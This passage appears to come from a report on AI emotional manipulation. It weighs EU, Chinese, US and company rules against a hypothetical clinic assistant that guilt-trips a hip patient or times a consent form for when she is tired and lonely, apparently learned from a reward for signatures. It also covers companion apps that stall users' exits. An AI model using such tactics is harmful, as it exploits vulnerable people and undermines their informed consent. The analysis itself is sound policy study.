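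With Version B, she may understand the risks perfectly well and still sign because she feels guilty about her daughter's holidays. On Faden and Beauchamp's scale, this is manipulation that she could resist, so her consent might still be valid if the remark only stung, but it would be doubtful if she felt that she could no longer refuse. Disclosing the tactic doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant added, "I mention your daughter because guilt makes people more likely to sign," she might refuse out of anger or feel just as guilty as before. The clinic would do better to leave out the remark about her daughter.

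In Version C, the patient has agreed to neither the modelling nor the influence. A line in the terms of use about "personalised messages" would not change that, because no patient would take it to mean the clinic waits until she is lonely to message her. An honest notice would have to say, "We're sending this now because you seem tired, and tired patients sign more often." Few clinics would send that notice, because it would defeat the purpose of waiting.

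Her agreement to the operation is separate, and the clinic may be able to repair it. A nurse could call the next day, explain how the assistant picked the hour, check that she understands the risks and ask whether she still wants to go ahead. If she does, the surgeon has her consent to operate, but she still never gave the clinic permission to track her mood or use it to get her signature.

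## How laws and AI companies define forbidden manipulation

Even if a nurse's call the next day secures the patient's consent to surgery, the clinic may not have been allowed to send the form that evening. Laws and company policies on manipulation differ on this because they use different tests for unacceptable influence. The test could be the technique, whether it is hidden, the person's vulnerability, the persuader's intent or the resulting harm. Version C is hard to judge by these tests because its method is hidden and its result may be good.

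### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans eight practices, and three of the bans bear on emotional influence. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission breaks it down into four conditions, all of which a case has to meet:

1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
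3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is significant harm to those people or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Commission counts a technique as "purposefully" manipulative if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if no human meant it to. Its example, citing Carroll and colleagues, is a system that learns manipulation from its training data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. An assistant that learned version C from a reward for signatures could therefore meet the second condition. The Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour,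 as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions.

Banned techniques are usually hidden. The Commission's list of subliminal techniques includes misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. An assistant that mentions the grandchildren whenever a patient asks about delirium might be doing this. But the ban also covers techniques that people notice and still cannot resist, so it includes some open pressure that Susser and colleagues would not call manipulation.

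In the Commission's view, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason if the persuader is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. A company persuades its customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge in order to serve them better, but it manipulates them if it secretly infers their emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Version C resembles the manipulative company, except that it involves a consent form rather than a product.

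Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. When the manipulation is highly personalised, they may instead look at its effect on a particular individual. Without that option, the clinic could defend version C by pointing out that most patients would ignore a form arriving at nine in the evening.

### When harm is significant

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission includes physical, psychological and financial harm, and tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up. Bruises would usually fall short. Several of its examples involve emotion:

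| Example | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| A companion app makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour | Significant harm |
| A companion app simulates emotion to keep users engaged, without causing unhealthy attachment or other serious harm | Outside the ban |
| A wellbeing chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water | Banned, even if the provider did not intend it |
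| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users away from smoking | Outside the ban |
| A music service infers users' moods and picks songs to match | Outside the ban |

The smoking example shows how much the ban depends on harm. The chatbot influences people below the level of their awareness, but it escapes the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to health is greater. Although the example doesn't mention consent, the Commission says elsewhere in the guidelines that subliminal techniques in medical treatment require the patient's explicit consent and must meet medical standards. A clinic therefore could not safely rely on the smoking example alone.

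Breaking the ban can cost a company 35 million euros or 7 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because these are the Act's heaviest fines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, illustrates the ban on manipulation with extreme cases, such as chatbots that promote self-harm or incite violence. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to think a system breaks the rules can complain to them. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so an authority or court could read the conditions more strictly or more leniently.

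### Which weaknesses the law protects

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but nobody has to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

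The Commission says loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under the ban on manipulative techniques. Poverty does count, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may too.

The hip patient is in her seventies, but version C would fall under this clause only if the assistant exploited a weakness that she has because of her age. The Commission mentions declining mental capacity and difficulty with modern technology, and gives the example of a system that targets expensive medical treatments at older people whose capacity has declined. An assistant that had learned to send forms late to patients over 70, because they rarely question the forms, might qualify. One that looks for lonely patients of any age probably would not, even if many of them are old.

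### Emotion recognition at work and in education

The third ban, in Article 5(1)(f), is on using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies even when there is no manipulation or harm. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban: emotions vary so much between cultures, situations and individuals that the scientific basis of such systems is in doubt, and workers and students are in a weak position to object.

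The wording of the ban doesn't mention how a system reads emotions, but the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, to match the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body, movement or behaviour, so the ban covers inferences from faces, voices and typing rhythm, but not from the content of written text. A university could not use a camera to detect whether students were bored, but on this reading it could analyse the wording of their messages for signs of boredom.

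The ban also depends on whose emotions are inferred. A call centre may monitor its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'. A patient is treated like a customer, though she may depend on her clinic as much as a worker depends on an employer. If the clinic's assistant inferred her mood from her voice on the phone, it would count as high-risk and would have to meet transparency requirements. The assistant in version C reads only what she writes, so neither the ban nor the high-risk rules for emotion recognition apply. The Act also treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so detecting that she is tired would not be emotion recognition even if the assistant listened to her voice.

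The narrow medical exception covers approved medical devices used for therapy, and assistance for autistic employees or students, but not a programme that checks staff for burnout.

### Consumer law without a threshold of significant harm

Some practices that fall short of the AI Act's threshold may still break EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices. The Commission explains that authorities need to show only that such a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. They don't have to prove that it changed anyone's behaviour or did significant harm. The EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if the seller presents it in a distorting way.

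EU law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. That standard suits an advertisement that everyone sees better than a message timed to reach one woman when she is tired. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, so the standard doesn't assume perfect rationality.

The Commission reviewed its main consumer laws in October 2024. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an article by the law firm AKD, says the Commission concluded that these laws no longer protect people adequately online and fail to address problems such as deceptive or addictive design. The Commission therefore scheduled a proposal for a new law, the Digital Fairness Act, for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* expects the law to cover addictive design and dark patterns, which are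 interfaces that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* argues for strong enforcement and cites the emotional tricks chatbots use to keep people engaged. A proposal would still need approval from the Parliament and the member states, so the Act does not yet restrict the clinic.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

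China has a law aimed specifically at emotional AI. Its interim measures on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main prohibitions. Providers may not

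- cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships
- manipulate users' emotions, or use similar methods, to lead them into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful rights and interests
- offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members.

Translators disagree about how much harm the first prohibition requires. Like Latham & Watkins's version, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, requires that the service both induce dependence and damage the user's relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" instead of "and", so inducing dependence would be enough. None of the three versions requires the harm to be significant.

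Two other articles don't depend on harm. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids the provider from obstructing the user's exit by continuing the conversation. This would rule out the pleas and teasing hooks that companion apps have used when people say goodbye. In the experiment with Jessie, the hook took up about a minute and a half of people's time, which would hardly count as significant harm under the AI Act.

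The measures also require providers to monitor users' feelings. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If a user seems to be becoming dependent, the service must prominently remind them that the replies come from an AI. Providers cannot do this without some emotional modelling. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, says in an interview in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that how to balance such protection with users' autonomy is still a key question.

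The fines are small. The highest is 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 US dollars), and it applies only if a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. But the authorities can also order a company to stop the service, and companies seem to have taken the rules seriously. Maynard's blog post *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* reports that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba announced they would remove companion chatbots from their main AI apps by the day the measures took effect.

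Customer service bots are exempt if they don't provide continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that only books appointments would be exempt, but one that chats with a lonely patient every evening might not be. Health services must also follow the health authorities' rules.

### New York and California

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. California requires a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is, and adds further protections for minors. As passed, neither law contains a general ban on emotional manipulation or on making adults emotionally dependent.

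*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares these laws with a draft of the Chinese measures. In Xin's analysis, the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool, lets adults decide how close to get to it, and intervenes to prevent extremes such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. Her contrast fits the rules on adults well. In New York, a chatbot may legally beg a lonely man to stay, provided that it reminds him that it is an AI and responds properly if he mentions suicide. He can choose to use such a chatbot, which the Chinese rules would not allow, but he gets little help if its begging persuades him to stay.

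### What AI companies forbid

Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Its example of manipulation is an AI that uses fear to pressure someone into an ill-informed decision that damages their health.

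Each of these definitions combines a method with a result, so they don't cover mixed cases. If an assistant exploits a patient's loneliness to get her to agree to an operation that is good for her, it uses the method of manipulation but produces the result of beneficial persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues' framework avoids this problem by judging the process separately from the outcome. King also doesn't say whether an honest appeal to emotion can be part of beneficial persuasion.

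DeepMind's safety framework now includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model in direct conversations to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold measures what a model can do, so it can't be used to decide which messages an assistant may send. A weak model could send every message in version C and stay far below the threshold.

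Anthropic's constitution sets rules for how its Claude models behave and is more specific about emotion. The version published in January 2026 allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. These rules combine Noggle's concern with fitting emotions and Susser's with hidden influence, and influence can break them without causing harm. Businesses that build on Claude may not use it to manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example through false urgency.

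The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, focused on whose agenda the assistant serves. They barred the assistant from pursuing its own agenda by psychologically manipulating users or concealing relevant facts, and later from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. They still allowed warmth and empathy. Getting signatures is the clinic's agenda, not the assistant's, so the rule about agendas fits version C less well than Anthropic's rule about exploiting weaknesses.

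A company can change its own policy at any time, and a patient has no regulator to complain to if a model violates the policy. But a policy can forbid much more than a law could reasonably punish, because breaking it doesn't lead to a fine of 35 million euros.

### Should a ban require significant harm?

The best argument for a threshold of significant harm is that so much ordinary influence works on feelings. A holiday advertisement makes people long for the sea, and a therapist may deliberately stir up a fear to treat it. The AI Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation, and that lawful medical treatment remains permissible. Without the threshold, a regulator would have to decide which emotional appeals are manipulative, and philosophers have not agreed on that. The threshold also gives companies a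 better idea of what they must avoid, which matters when the fine is so large.

A threshold also directs regulators to the worst cases. A chatbot that draws a teenager towards suicide deserves more attention than one that makes a shopper feel guilty about not completing a purchase.

The main argument against the threshold is that it misses wrongs that do no measurable damage. If the operation goes equally well in versions A, B and C, a law based on results treats them alike, even though the clinic in version C deliberately waited until the patient was least able to refuse. Kirk and colleagues' trial raises a similar problem, because people became more attached to the AI while their emotional and social health did not detectably change over a month. Psychological harm can also build up slowly, as the Commission acknowledges, so proof may come only after many people have suffered it.

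Risks that are small for each person are also difficult to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant uses version C on 10,000 patients, and this leads 500 to sign who would otherwise have waited. If each of those 500 has a 2 percent chance of a serious complication, about ten will have one. The Commission tells authorities to consider how many people a system affects, which suggests that they should consider those ten cases and not just each patient's small risk. But the operation may also have spared hundreds of people a year of pain, and the Commission weighed the benefits against the discomfort in its smoking example.

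A law could protect advertising and therapy without a harm threshold by allowing emotional influence that people expect or have agreed to, and forbidding influence that depends on their not knowing about it. The Commission already relies on consent in its discussion of medical treatment. Such a law would permit the holiday advertisement and the therapist's work but forbid version C. Regulators would have to decide what people can reasonably expect, which is harder to establish than a physical injury.

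The threshold is therefore easier to defend as a condition for very large fines than as part of the definition of manipulation. A practice below the threshold can still be wrong, and lighter rules, such as a duty to disclose or a patient's right to cancel, could address it.

### How the rules apply to A, B and C

Version A is lawful under all of these rules, provided that the patient knows she is talking to an AI. The assistant gives accurate information about a risk she has not asked about and leaves her time to decide. The other two versions are less certain:

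| Rule | What is decisive | Version B (guilt) | Version C (timing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulative techniques | Technique, impaired decision and significant harm | Probably allowed | Uncertain, because of the harm condition |
| AI Act, vulnerabilities | Weakness due to age, disability or social situation, and significant harm | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, unless it exploits her age |
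| AI Act, emotion recognition | Setting and type of data | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU consumer law | Likely effect on an average consumer | Uncertain | Uncertain, but a stronger case than B |
| China's measures | Emotional interaction, manipulation and an unreasonable, harmful decision | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| DeepMind's definition | Exploited vulnerability and a harmful choice | Not covered if the operation is good for her | Not covered if the operation is good for her |
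| Anthropic's constitution | Accuracy, relevance and exploited weakness | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |

In version B, the remark about her daughter's holidays is true and the patient can see what it is meant to do. An authority would have trouble showing that it appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, unless her guilt was too strong to resist. Consumer law might still forbid the remark if the clinic sells the operation, since even a true remark can be part of an aggressive sales practice. Under Anthropic's rule, the clinic could argue that the burden on her family is relevant to her decision, but that defence is weak if the assistant chose the remark because guilt makes patients more likely to sign.

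Version C probably meets the AI Act's condition on technique. Whether it impaired her decision depends on how tired she was and whether she would have signed the next morning. Harm is the hardest condition to judge. If she recovers well, there is little harm to show. If she has weeks of delirium after an operation she would otherwise have declined, the harm may well be significant, and the clinic could have foreseen it because the risk is well known. The same message could therefore be lawful if sent to a healthy 60-year-old patient but unlawful if sent to a frail 85-year-old.

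The Chinese measures raise a similar difficulty, because a decision to have an operation that her surgeon recommends is hard to call unreasonable. The clinic could also break EU data protection law without manipulating her. An estimate of her mood is personal data, so the clinic needs a legal basis for processing it, whether or not the estimate affects her decision.
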